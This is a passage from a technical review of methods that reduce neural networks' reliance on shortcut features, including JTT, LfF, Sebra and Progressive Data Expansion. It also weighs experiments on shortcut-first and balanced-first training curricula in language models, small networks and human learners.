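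One of the paper's experiments used coloured handwritten digits in ten classes, with a balanced test set. At ρ = 0.995, ordinary training reached 35.3% accuracy and LfF reached 63.4%. At ρ = 0.95 the gain was smaller, from 77.6% to 85.4%.

Liu and colleagues later compared both methods on four datasets. Besides Waterbirds, these were CelebA (hair colour in celebrity portraits, with gender as the shortcut), MultiNLI (how two sentences relate, with negation words as the shortcut) and CivilComments (toxic comments, with mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut). The figures are worst-group accuracies:

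| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. Later work has improved substantially on both methods, but much of it keeps their basic design. Curriculum Debiasing, for instance, also uses a biased auxiliary model.

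### When to stop the biased network

If training of the biased network stops too early, the network makes errors of every kind, and if it stops too late, the network has memorised the counterexamples. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when this network was trained for 40 to 60 epochs and less well outside that range.

Liu and colleagues chose T using validation images with group labels. When they chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% for JTT and from 78.0% to 44.1% for LfF. JTT still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set, about 120 images, but only 76.0% with a twentieth. Labelling even 120 images requires knowing what the shortcut is, so these methods mainly reduce the amount of labelling.

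Frequently updating the error set while the final network trained hurt JTT's performance. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with a new error set every 10 epochs, compared with 88.6% with one every 50 epochs. A network that has trained on the upweighted examples makes different errors, which are less useful for finding the counterexamples.

Limiting the size of the biased network is an alternative to stopping it early. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) used a network with a single convolutional layer of four channels. They took pairs of classes from a standard set of small photographs and added a shortcut, such as a short coloured line in one corner, to 30% of the images. They then weighted each image in the final training by the small network's probability of misclassifying it. A simple classifier using only these weights could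 tell images with the line from images without it 91.5% of the time.

When the weights came from a full-size network, the figure was 70.0%, no better than always answering "no line", since 70% of the images had none. So the large network's weights did not help the classifier. This test was easier than finding counterexamples, though, because the images without a line lacked the shortcut rather than contradicting it.

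### Starting the final network from the biased one

Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, got better results than JTT while keeping the biased network's weights. JTT discards those weights, which seems sensible if an early shortcut is hard to remove. Han, Kim and colleagues instead trained a biased network with generalised cross-entropy and then continued training it on resampled data, drawing each example with probability proportional to 1 − p, where p is the biased network's probability for the correct label.

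If the biased network's probabilities match the shortcut's true reliability, this resampling produces an even mixture of confirming examples and counterexamples. At ρ = 0.95, it draws each counterexample nineteen times as often as each confirming example, which exactly offsets the counterexamples' rarity. The method is thus close to a curriculum that starts with the shortcut and then switches to balanced data.

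On coloured digits at ρ = 0.995, the continued network reached 97.5% on a mostly unbiased test set. A final network trained from scratch, with everything else the same, reached 66.5%, not much above the 60.9% from ordinary training. On face photographs where gender was a shortcut for age, accuracy on counterexamples was 76.8% with the biased starting point and 55.6% without it.

Han and colleagues explain that their resampling rule assumes a higher loss on counterexamples than on confirming examples, which is true of a biased network but not of a fresh one. The biased network may also have learned something useful about digits and faces from the confirming examples, which a fresh network trained mostly on a few counterexamples would lack. Training a fresh network can still work, since JTT reached 85.8% on the same digits. But in these experiments, the weights that carried the shortcut did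 not stop the network from learning the core feature once the mixture of examples changed.

### When the shortcut does not come first

All these methods assume that at some point the biased network has learned the shortcut but not yet the core feature. *Learning from Failure* found an exception when it swapped the roles of digit and colour, making colour the label and digit the potential shortcut. The losses on confirming examples and counterexamples were then almost indistinguishable throughout training, so a biased network could not help to find the counterexamples. It wasn't needed either, because accuracy on balanced data was 99.97%. The difficult cases are those in which the shortcut is hard enough that the network learns it alongside the core feature, but easy enough that it still does harm.

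Qiu and colleagues tested such cases by pausing the first network after every epoch, applying JTT and a clustering method called SPARE, and comparing the selected examples with the true counterexamples. They measured the match with the Jaccard score, the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one, which is 1 for a perfect match. On parity data, where the network learns the shortcut much earlier than the core feature, both methods recovered the counterexamples well.

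They did much worse on staircase data with a ten-coordinate shortcut and a fourteen-coordinate core feature, and on the cat and dog images paired with trucks and cars. The best Jaccard score at any epoch was below 0.5 on both, so a better stopping time would not have solved the problem. Training a second time with the best selection found did not improve worst-group accuracy, which ended at 42% on the staircase and 53% on the images, where guessing would give 50%.

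The low Jaccard score doesn't explain this failure by itself. JTT helped a great deal on Waterbirds, even though its error set there had a score of only about 0.31, based on the approximate counts above. The difference may be partly because the wrongly selected Waterbirds images made up for a shortage of waterbirds. The staircase and cat-dog data have equal numbers of examples in each class, so wrong selections bring no such benefit there.

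The same problem appears when a dataset has several shortcuts of different difficulty. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a second object in the picture are shortcuts. In *Sebra*, Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary training learned the background first, then the second object and the car at the same time. A single set of errors cannot separate the three. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, almost the same as ordinary training's 33.2%.

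Sebra replaces the error set with a ranking. Once the network gives an example's correct label a probability p above a threshold, that example receives a rank and permanently leaves the training set. When the examples it can classify from the background are gone, the network has to reduce its loss another way, so it learns the next easiest feature. Sebra also multiplies the gradient of each remaining example by p^(1/β), where β is a hyperparameter. This is the factor from generalised cross-entropy, with 1/β in place of q.

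Kappiyath and colleagues measured how well the ranking correlated with the ideal order, which runs from examples with both shortcuts to examples with neither. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. Ranking examples by when an ordinary network learned them gave 0.12. Dropping learned examples raised this to 0.79, and adding the weights raised it to 0.85.

The final network then trains on pairs of images from the same class. The loss pushes apart the representations of images with equal rank, which probably share a shortcut, and pulls each image towards later-ranked ones, which probably lack it. This method achieved 73.8% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, close to the 75.7% of Group DRO, which used labels for both shortcuts.

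### Mislabelled and merely hard examples

A biased network also makes errors for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) points out that generalised cross-entropy was originally a remedy for wrong labels. It makes a network fit the easy, correctly labelled examples quickly and the mislabelled ones slowly. LfF uses the same behaviour for nearly the opposite purpose, giving the slowly fitted examples more weight when training the final network.

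A small amount of label noise can therefore put many wrong labels in the error set. Suppose 2% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong and the biased network classified purely by background. It would misclassify about 235 correctly labelled counterexamples and 91 mislabelled confirming examples, so 28% of the error set would have wrong labels. At ρ = 0.995 the share would be 80%, because there are so few real counterexamples. Upweighting a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird and shown in a forest pushes the final network away from both the core feature and the shortcut.

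Correctly labelled examples can also be hard because the bird is small, hidden or unusual. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) show that difficulty is a useful sign of a counterexample on some datasets but not on others. They trained networks on only the 10% of examples with the highest scores on EL2N, a standard measure of a network's error on an example. Worst-group accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds, but 35.2% on MetaShift, another image dataset with shortcuts, and 28.5% on a version of UrbanCars.

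Their own method gives each example two difficulty scores. For the shortcut score, they train a biased network and reweight the examples after each epoch by exp(−loss/median loss). An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05. The shortcut score is the example's average loss during this training.

The core score comes from a second network, trained with the biased network frozen and the logarithms of its probabilities added to the new network's output scores. If the biased network gives "landbird" 0.95 and "waterbird" 0.05, the landbird score starts 2.94 ahead. Because the combined scores already include the shortcut, the pushes on it cancel from the start as long as the biased network's probabilities are accurate, and the new network can lower the loss only by learning something else. The new network's average loss on an example is that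 example's core score. For the 100 Waterbirds images with the highest core scores, these scores closely matched the losses of a network trained on the birds without backgrounds (a cosine similarity of 0.918).

Fazla and Hashemi select a tenth of the training set, starting with examples that have high shortcut scores and filling the remaining places with confirming examples chosen by core score. They then train a final network on this subset as usual.

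| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, full data with balanced classes | Worst-group accuracy, selected 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 84.3% |

The method used no group labels, not even for validation, so it avoids one of JTT's main weaknesses. It handles hard examples better than mislabelled ones, because a confirming example with a wrong label has a high shortcut score, and the selection rule draws at random from the high-scoring group without checking the core score.

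### Countering the shortcut within one network

Some training sets have no counterexamples. In BAR, a set of action photographs, every training image of climbing has a usual background, such as rock, while the test images have others, such as ice. Without counterexamples, an error set can contain only hard or mislabelled examples. In the comparison by Han and colleagues, JTT scored 63.6% on BAR, compared with 63.2% for ordinary training.

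Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, removed the easy feature from the network instead of reweighting the data. They attached a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and trained it to predict the label from that layer's activity, while the main network trained as usual. The auxiliary network's gradient did not flow back into the main network, so the auxiliary network could use only features that were already there. At regular intervals, they froze the auxiliary network and trained the layers below it until its prediction was close to uniform over the classes. This erased the features that made the label easy to predict at that depth, so the later layers had to use the remaining ones.

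One test of the sieve used images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The digit and the vehicle both always agreed with the label, and an ordinary network based its answers entirely on the digit. The sieve made the digit less decodable in the higher layers and the vehicle more decodable. Its relative improvement over competing methods was 3.2% on BAR and about 11% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard networks misclassify.

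The sieve removes easy features, whether or not they are shortcuts, and Tiwari and Shenoy note that the simple feature is sometimes the best predictor. They therefore use validation accuracy to choose the depth and frequency of erasure, with no erasure as one option. This protects a useful simple feature, but it can also protect a shortcut if the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images.

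The same early layers can also help identify examples with spurious features. In *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2024) describe early readouts, which are predictions from a linear classifier on an intermediate layer. These predictions were wrong more often on examples with spurious features, and more confident in those errors than in others. Tiwari and Shenoy used this pattern in distillation, where a small network learns partly from the outputs of a larger one, to adjust how much the small network relied on the larger one for each example. Worst-group accuracy improved on all four datasets they tried, and overall accuracy improved on three.

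Another option is to give the network a substitute for the shortcut, so that training pushes it less to learn the shortcut from the image. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called ETF-Debias. The method assigns a fixed vector to each value of the shortcut, for example one to land and another to water, and attaches the matching vector to the image features before they reach the final classifier. An extra loss term encourages the classifier to use the attached vector for the shortcut, and at test time a vector of zeros replaces it. The fixed vectors form a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF), meaning that they are equally far apart and as widely separated as possible. Randomly chosen vectors worked much worse.

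At ρ = 0.995, accuracy on balanced test data rose from 32.2% to 71.6% on coloured digits and from 53.3% to 73.6% on the face photographs. But every training image needs a label for the shortcut, which the methods based on a biased network do not require.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a biased feature space is hard to reverse once it has formed. In their ordinary training run on corrupted photographs at ρ = 0.95, the network fitted the confirming examples in the first 60 of 500 epochs. Its training loss on the counterexamples later fell to zero too, but its accuracy on new counterexamples stayed low. The mixture of examples never changed during the run, so the low accuracy could mean that the early shortcut was permanent or only that the network had memorised the few counterexamples. Han and colleagues' networks also began with a strongly biased feature space, but they learned the core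 feature well once the researchers resampled the data.

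## Shortcut first, counterexamples later

Han and colleagues moved their network from biased training to resampled data in a single step, but a shortcut-first curriculum can also change the mixture gradually. Two experiments give the strongest support for starting with the shortcut. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned language models in this order, and *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to teach a small classification task to people and simple networks.

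### A schedule for fine-tuning language models

Lee and colleagues worked with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained language model by training a small number of weights. Adapters insert small layers between existing ones, and LoRA adds a compact correction to the existing weight matrices. On BERT, each method trained fewer than 1% as many weights as the full model has. The adapted models fitted confirming examples about as fast as fully fine-tuned ones but were slow to fit counterexamples, and slower still when they had fewer trainable weights.

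The main tests concern two shortcuts. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a network can answer that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear there. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs where this is right and 261 where it is wrong, so ρ is 0.89 among pairs where the shortcut applies. About half of the 261 have a negation in the first sentence only, and a network could get those right with another shortcut. They then built a test set, HANS, in which the shortcut always applies and is wrong half the time. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

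FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence. Its shortcut is the wording of the claim, because phrases such as "did not" occur mostly in claims that the evidence refutes. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier that never saw the evidence, and it scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They wrote new claims and evidence for their test set, FEVER-Symmetric, so that every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it.

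A network that uses only the shortcut scores 50% on both test sets. Lee and colleagues describe scores near 50% as close to random guessing, but a network that scores 50% on HANS and over 80% on ordinary MNLI questions is probably not guessing. The four models that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested scored nearly 100% on the HANS pairs where the shortcut works and mostly below 10% on the others.

To build the curriculum, Lee and colleagues first train a biased network, here a very small version of BERT, and record the probability p that it gives to each example's correct label. At the start of each epoch they draw a new training set for the main model, and include each example with probability

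P = α · p^S, where S = β − 2t/T

Here t is the current epoch, T is the total number of epochs, α controls how much of the data each epoch uses, and β sets the starting mixture. The rule favours confirming examples while S is positive, treats all examples alike at S = 0, and favours counterexamples when S is negative. The table tracks a confirming example with p = 0.9 and a counterexample with p = 0.1, using α = 0.5 and β = 1. The last column gives the resulting mixture for a dataset with ρ = 0.9.

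| Point in training | S | P, confirming example | P, counterexample | Counterexamples in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Halfway | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| End | −1 | 0.56 | 1 | 17% |

For the counterexample at the end, the formula gives 5, which is not a probability, so the table assumes that such an example enters the training set only once. Under this assumption, the mixture never comes close to balanced, and counterexamples end at less than twice their natural share.

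The results for BERT, in per cent, are medians of three runs:

| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, ordinary | 84.6 | 62.5 | 85.6 | 63.2 |
| Adapter, ordinary | 82.6 | 52.5 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
| Adapter, curriculum | 84.1 | 64.1 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| LoRA, ordinary | 83.6 | 51.0 | 85.8 | 56.4 |
| LoRA, curriculum | 84.3 | 58.2 | 88.6 | 63.7 |

The curriculum helped in every comparison that kept the kind of fine-tuning the same. It brought the adapter roughly to the level of BERT with all its weights trained in the ordinary way, so much of the gain comes from removing a handicap that adapters introduce. The comparison may also slightly overstate the curriculum's benefit, because Lee and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best MNLI accuracy, and the ordinary adapter's HANS accuracy was still rising after that point.

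Lee and colleagues also compared the curriculum with methods that emphasise counterexamples from the first epoch, using the same small model to find the counterexamples in every case. Simple reweighting reached 60.0% on HANS and 61.0% on FEVER-Symmetric, a little below the curriculum. On a third test, of whether two similarly worded questions mean the same thing, reweighting scored 50.9% and the curriculum only 39.7%. Averaged over the three tests, reweighting was slightly ahead, but on ordinary questions it averaged 79.3% against the curriculum's 87.3%. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to what a model learns about the task itself from the confirming examples before it trains on the harder ones.

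### Which part of the schedule does the work

To test the order itself, Lee and colleagues ran the schedule forwards and backwards while training LoRA on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights:

| Order | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-first | 86.3 | 65.1 | 89.9 | 67.3 |
| No curriculum | 86.0 | 61.3 | 89.9 | 65.2 |
| Reversed | 85.7 | 59.8 | 83.1 | 59.4 |

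The ranking is the same on both shortcut tests, but neither gap isolates the effect of early exposure. The runs without a curriculum use ordinary LoRA training on the whole dataset, so they differ from the shortcut-first runs in the selection and frequency of examples as well as their order. The reversed schedule is a better match because it uses the same mixtures, but it ends on the one richest in confirming examples. Networks tend to do best on the kind of data they saw most recently, and this recency effect alone could make the reversed runs rank last.

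Other results suggest that the later stages of training matter more than the beginning. In one variant, Lee and colleagues started with the easy examples and added harder ones without removing the easy ones. The order was still shortcut-first, but training ended on the full dataset in its natural proportions. Accuracy was 50.7% on HANS, slightly below ordinary adapter training, and 59.1% on FEVER-Symmetric, slightly above it.

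The results for different values of α support the same conclusion. In the idealised dataset from the earlier table, training starts with 1% counterexamples whatever the value of α. The final mixture depends on α, because a large α makes the confirming examples almost certain to enter the training set too. The second column below comes from applying the sampling rule to that dataset, and the accuracies are those that Lee and colleagues measured with adapters on BERT.

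| α | Counterexamples in the last epoch | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 81.2 | 69.4 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 84.1 | 64.1 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 83.4 | 51.2 |

At α = 1, the model trains first on strongly skewed data and then on the natural mixture. Its HANS score is what a network would get by relying almost completely on the shortcut, so the skewed phase alone didn't help. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because a smaller α also means fewer examples per epoch, but the pattern fits the earlier calculation, in which a learned shortcut stops holding back the core feature only when the mixture changes.

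The setting β works more like a dose of early exposure. S stays positive for a fraction β/2 of training, so raising β lengthens the phase that favours confirming examples. These runs used α = 0.4:

| β | Share of training that favours confirming examples | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 83.8 | 63.4 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 84.1 | 64.8 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 83.7 | 65.8 |
| 1.2 | 60% | 83.9 | 63.1 |
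| 1.3 | 65% | 83.7 | 57.2 |
| 1.4 | 70% | 83.9 | 50.1 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 83.7 | 52.9 |

Accuracy on HANS hardly changes when the early phase takes up between a quarter and three fifths of training. With a longer early phase, it falls to about 50%, but ordinary MNLI accuracy does not show a corresponding drop. The flat part of the curve is mildly reassuring for advocates of early exposure, because a fairly long phase of shortcut-heavy training did no visible harm, but it is weak evidence of a benefit. The best score is only 2.4 points above the score for the shortest phase, and HANS scores can vary a great deal between runs, as McCoy, Min and Linzen found when they fine-tuned BERT 100 times. The sweep also has no run without an early phase.

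The collapse may occur because a longer early phase entrenches the shortcut, or because it leaves too little time to learn from the counterexamples, since total training time is fixed. At β = 1.4, the phase that favours counterexamples takes up only 30% of training. Lengthening the early phase while keeping the later phase the same length would distinguish between these explanations.

### Teaching a rule before its exceptions

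Rubruck and colleagues controlled exposure more tightly, in a task with only eight inputs. These are drawings of bugs that differ in their wings, body pattern and antennae, with two versions of each, and the learner must sort them into good and bad bugs. Sorting by one of these features gives the right answer for six of the bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. This rule serves as the shortcut, with ρ = 0.75, and the two exceptions are the counterexamples.

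Training consisted of five blocks of 48 trials, with feedback after each answer. In the rule-first order, the blocks contained 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 exceptions. The exceptions-first order reversed this sequence, and a constant mixture had 12 in every block. All three orders therefore included 60 exceptions in 240 trials, which removes the difference in total exposure that complicates the language-model results.

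The researchers recruited 207 people and assigned each to one of the orders. They then trained 207 networks, each on the exact sequence of trials that one person had seen. Each network had three inputs, 32 hidden units and very small starting weights. The researchers added random noise to its hidden activity and replaced 30% of its answers with guesses. They chose these settings to match the human learning curves as closely as possible, so the resemblance between people and networks is partly a result of that choice. The benefit of the rule-first order depends less on it, since the benefit appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of noise and learning rate they tried.

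After training, everyone classified the eight bugs again without feedback. The researchers compared each learner's answers with a list of possible strategies and picked the one that fitted best:

| Order | People using rule and exceptions | People using rule only | Networks using rule and exceptions | Networks using rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule first | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| Constant mixture | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
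| Exceptions first | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

During rule-first training, the networks' accuracy on exceptions first fell to about 22%, well below chance, because they were applying the rule to every bug. By the final test, their accuracy on exceptions was 7.1 percentage points higher than after the constant mixture, while that of the exceptions-first networks was 12.9 points lower. Rule-first training also lowered the networks' accuracy on bugs that follow the rule by 2.4 points, a drop that people did not show.

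The human result agrees with earlier work. In *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding*, Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack (2021) asked people to sort flowers and withheld the exceptions from some of them until the second block. Those people did better on exceptions in the final test, although the improvement came from the exceptions in only one of the two categories.

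Recency could again explain the ranking, since the last block was half exceptions in one order and had none in another. Rubruck and colleagues checked this by retraining the networks of this first experiment with one more block, which had the same composition for every network. They call the block balanced because each of the eight bugs appears six times, so a quarter of its trials are exceptions. Averaged over 20 repetitions, the rule-first advantage on exceptions fell from 6.3 points to 4.0. The small loss on rule-following bugs and the disadvantage of the exceptions-first order both disappeared.

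This control supports early exposure to the rule, but it reduces the effect by about a third. It also shows that a reversed curriculum can be a misleading comparison. The exceptions-first networks looked by far the worst at the end of training, yet 48 more trials brought them level with the constant mixture. The reversed runs on Llama had no such final phase, so some or all of their deficit may also have been temporary. All the bug networks trained for only a few hundred trials, so the remaining 4-point advantage may reflect faster learning. The experiment does not show whether it would last if every network trained until it stopped improving.

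### Does the curriculum recover lost directions?

Rubruck and colleagues propose that the curriculum helps networks recover distinctions they have lost. A network that follows only the rule needs to tell the bugs apart in just one respect, so its hidden activity shrinks to little more than a single direction. Features that do not help with the rule then produce almost no activity. In a two-layer network, the gradient on a hidden unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, while the gradient on the outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's activity. If the outgoing weight and the activity are both close to zero along some direction, both gradients are small and learning in that direction is slow. Because the rule gets every exception wrong, a growing number of exceptions would produce a stronger and more consistent gradient along the missing direction.

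They measured how many directions the hidden activity used with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the activity along its main directions, the ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

It is 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and 2 when two directions share it equally. With variances of 9 and 1 it is 1.22, so a weak second direction raises it only slightly.

At the end of training, the ratio averaged 2.37 in the rule-first networks and 2.27 in those trained on the constant mixture. The difference is small, but as predicted, it came from the exceptions. Rule-first networks separated the two exceptions from each other more widely, while their separation of the rule-following bugs was about the same. Across all networks, the ratio had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on exceptions. This supports the explanation only modestly, because a network whose activity lies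 entirely along the rule direction cannot classify the exceptions correctly. Networks that learn the exceptions must therefore use more directions, whatever caused them to learn.

A second experiment manipulated the compression directly. Before the rule-and-exceptions task, learners trained on a different set of bugs. In one group, a single feature determined the answer. In the other, the answer was the exclusive-or of two features, so learners had to track both. The networks' participation ratios were 1.09 after single-feature pretraining and 2.93 after exclusive-or pretraining. If the curriculum works by restoring lost directions, it should help the more compressed networks more, and it did. Compared with a constant mixture, it raised accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points after single-feature pretraining and by 1.8 points after exclusive-or pretraining.

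The same experiment with 1,027 people had a similar outcome. The curriculum raised the share of people using both the rule and the exceptions in the last training block from 41.7% to 78.8% after single-feature pretraining, and from 51.4% to 73.4% after exclusive-or pretraining. Among people with single-feature pretraining, those whose reaction times suggested they had come to attend most narrowly to the one useful feature gained most from the curriculum.

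The researchers then repeated the network experiment with the hidden layer frozen at its random starting weights, so only the output weights could change. Pretraining could no longer compress anything, and the difference between the two groups disappeared. This is good evidence that changes in the hidden layer explain why pretraining affects how much the curriculum helps. But the curriculum still helped, by 11.1 points after single-feature pretraining and 11.3 after exclusive-or pretraining. These networks had no compressed directions to recover, so recovering them can't be the whole reason the curriculum works.

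The frozen networks gained more from the curriculum than the ordinary ones, though the two gains are hard to compare because the frozen networks needed starting weights a hundred times as large. Recency is a likely source of their gain. The loss is convex in the output weights alone, so the order should stop mattering with enough training, but 240 trials may well be too few for that. Only the first experiment included the extra block that would have tested this. Without that block, it is also unclear how much of the 1.8-point benefit in the exclusive-or networks would have lasted.

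### Why exceptions differ from counterexamples

The result for bugs transfers only partly to shortcuts such as the background in Waterbirds, because the rule about bugs is partly right. Code each feature as +1 or −1, let x₂ be the feature in the rule, and let the exceptions be the two bugs with x₁ = +1 and x₃ = −1. The correct label is then

½(x₂ − x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃)

The rule, x₂, is one of the terms in this sum. A network that learns it first has learned part of the answer and has to keep that part while adding the rest, as with the staircase functions of Qiu and colleagues. A similar formula for Waterbirds would not include the background. If a network kept its response to the background at full strength and added something for the exceptions, as the successful bug networks did with their rule, it would still be relying on the shortcut.

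In the bug task, memorising the two exceptions is a correct solution, because the final test uses the same eight drawings as training. It doesn't work with photographs or sentences, where the counterexamples in the test set are new. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear classifier whose inputs contain a core feature, a shortcut that it learns faster, and noise unique to each example. The paper proves that, in the limit of a very large training set and with enough dimensions of noise, the classifier gets every training example right but still follows the shortcut on new ones. It fits the counterexamples through their noise, so it does not need the core feature to fit them. When the noise is negligible, the same classifier ends up relying on the core feature alone. A curriculum that repeats a few counterexamples many times in its later phase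 could also lead to memorisation. HANS and FEVER-Symmetric at least test for this, because their sentences are not in the training data.

An overlapping group of researchers studied a case where networks could build on early learning instead of having to abandon it. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the input. When one task made up 90% of the data at first and the mixture gradually became even, all 100 networks learned to do both on new inputs. With an even mixture throughout, only 22 of 100 did. Learning one task first was very useful here, but the networks needed both tasks in the end, so they had nothing to unlearn.

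In the same paper, Bruijns and colleagues trained networks on artificial sentences about people, some of which broke fixed constraints, such as the rule that anyone called Alice must be a builder. The share of violations rose from 5% to 80% during training or fell from 80% to 5%. All networks then trained for another 200 epochs on sentences without violations. Violations almost disappeared from freely generated text, whichever order the networks had been trained in. On prompts designed to trigger a particular constraint, however, networks that had started with few violations did as well as networks with 5% throughout, while those that had started with many did as badly as networks with 80% throughout.

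Here the network first learned a pattern that it later had to unlearn, as it would a shortcut, and starting with that pattern was clearly harmful. The violations were not a shortcut in the full sense, because they did not offer an easy feature that first predicts the right answer and then produces informative errors. Even so, the result is a reason not to count the bug experiment as direct evidence that a network will unlearn a shortcut more easily if it learns the shortcut first.

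## Balanced data first, and why the experiments disagree

If starting with an unwanted pattern does harm, as it did with Bruijns and colleagues' artificial sentences, one remedy is to introduce the pattern later. The network first trains on data in which the shortcut does not predict the label. The majority of examples, which fit the shortcut, are added only after the network has begun to learn the core feature.

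### A balanced warm-up

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, developed a curriculum of this kind, called Progressive Data Expansion (PDE). It needs a group label for every training example and has three steps:

1. Reduce every group to the size of the smallest one by random sampling, and train on this balanced set.
2. Add a few of the remaining examples, train for several epochs, and repeat.
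3. Keep the version of the network that had the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

The method grew out of an analysis of a two-layer network that cubes each neuron's response. Every input has a core patch of strength β_c, a shortcut patch of strength β_s and a patch of noise, in random order. Let x_t measure how closely a neuron's weights line up with one of the two features after t steps. Early in training,

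x_{t+1} = x_t + ηA·x_t²

Ignoring constants and slowly varying factors, A is at most β_c³ for the core feature and at least β_s³(2ρ−1) for the shortcut. Confirming examples and counterexamples push the shortcut in opposite directions, so the factor 2ρ−1 is the share of the first minus the share of the second.

Since growth depends on the square of x, a modest lead soon becomes very large. For small steps the solution is x₀/(1 − ηA·x₀t), which shoots up as ηA·x₀t approaches 1. If both features start at the same x₀ and the shortcut's A is twice the core feature's, the core feature has only doubled by the time the shortcut shoots up. In the paper's simulated data, with β_c = 0.2, β_s = 1 and ρ = 0.98, the shortcut's A is 120 times the core feature's, and the core feature would have grown by less than 1% by then.

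Deng and colleagues prove that when β_c³ < β_s³(2ρ−1), the network ends this early phase with zero worst-group accuracy. At ρ = 0.95, this happens whenever the core feature is less than about 97% as strong as the shortcut. At ρ = 0.5, the condition can't hold. Confirming examples and counterexamples cancel, so the gradient on the shortcut is zero from the start.

The proof covers the warm-up but not the expansion. Once confirming examples outnumber counterexamples, the cancellation ends. By the margin calculation given earlier for the logistic loss, the best shortcut margin at ρ = 0.95 is at least 1.47 however well the network knows the core feature, so enough training on skewed data should build a shortcut even in a network that starts without one. Deng and colleagues expect momentum to help prevent this. With momentum, each step follows a running average of past gradients,

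g ← γg + (1−γ)∇L

and after the warm-up this average still points towards the core feature. But the memory is short. At γ = 0.9, the value in their simulation, the warm-up gradients make up less than 1% of the average after 44 steps. Any longer protection has to come from the weights themselves.

The simulation had 10,000 training examples at ρ = 0.98, and tested the parts of the method separately:

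| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% |
| Warm-up, then all remaining data at once, momentum reset | 67.7% |
| Warm-up, then all remaining data at once | 74.2% |
| Warm-up, then gradual expansion, momentum reset | 92.5% |
| Warm-up, then gradual expansion | 93.0% |

Expanding gradually added about 20 points or more, while keeping the momentum during gradual expansion added only half a point. Momentum seemed to matter more on Waterbirds, since accuracy fell quickly after the researchers reset the optimiser.

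### How much of the shortcut PDE networks saw

The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so the warm-up set had 224, less than 5% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 86.0% after the warm-up and 90.3% after the expansion. In the same paper, ordinary training reached 70.0% and Group DRO 86.7%. PDE was also about ten times faster than Group DRO.

The training schedule counts against reading this result as evidence that early balance protects a network when shortcut-rich data arrive later. The networks that Deng and colleagues kept had trained, on average, for the equivalent of 8.9 passes through the full dataset. The warm-up, 140 epochs on 224 images, accounts for 6.5 of these. The expansion added ten images every ten epochs, so it added only about 45 in the remaining time. The network that scored 90.3% had therefore seen roughly 270 of the 4,795 training images. Even if all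 the added images were confirming examples, ρ in its training set was still below 0.6.

The effect is more extreme on the celebrity portraits in CelebA. The warm-up set had 5,548 portraits, and by the same arithmetic the average run reached its best point during the first expansion, after adding 50 more. Worst-group accuracy rose from 87.8% to 91.0%. Fifty portraits can hardly explain that gain, so the extra training is the likelier cause.

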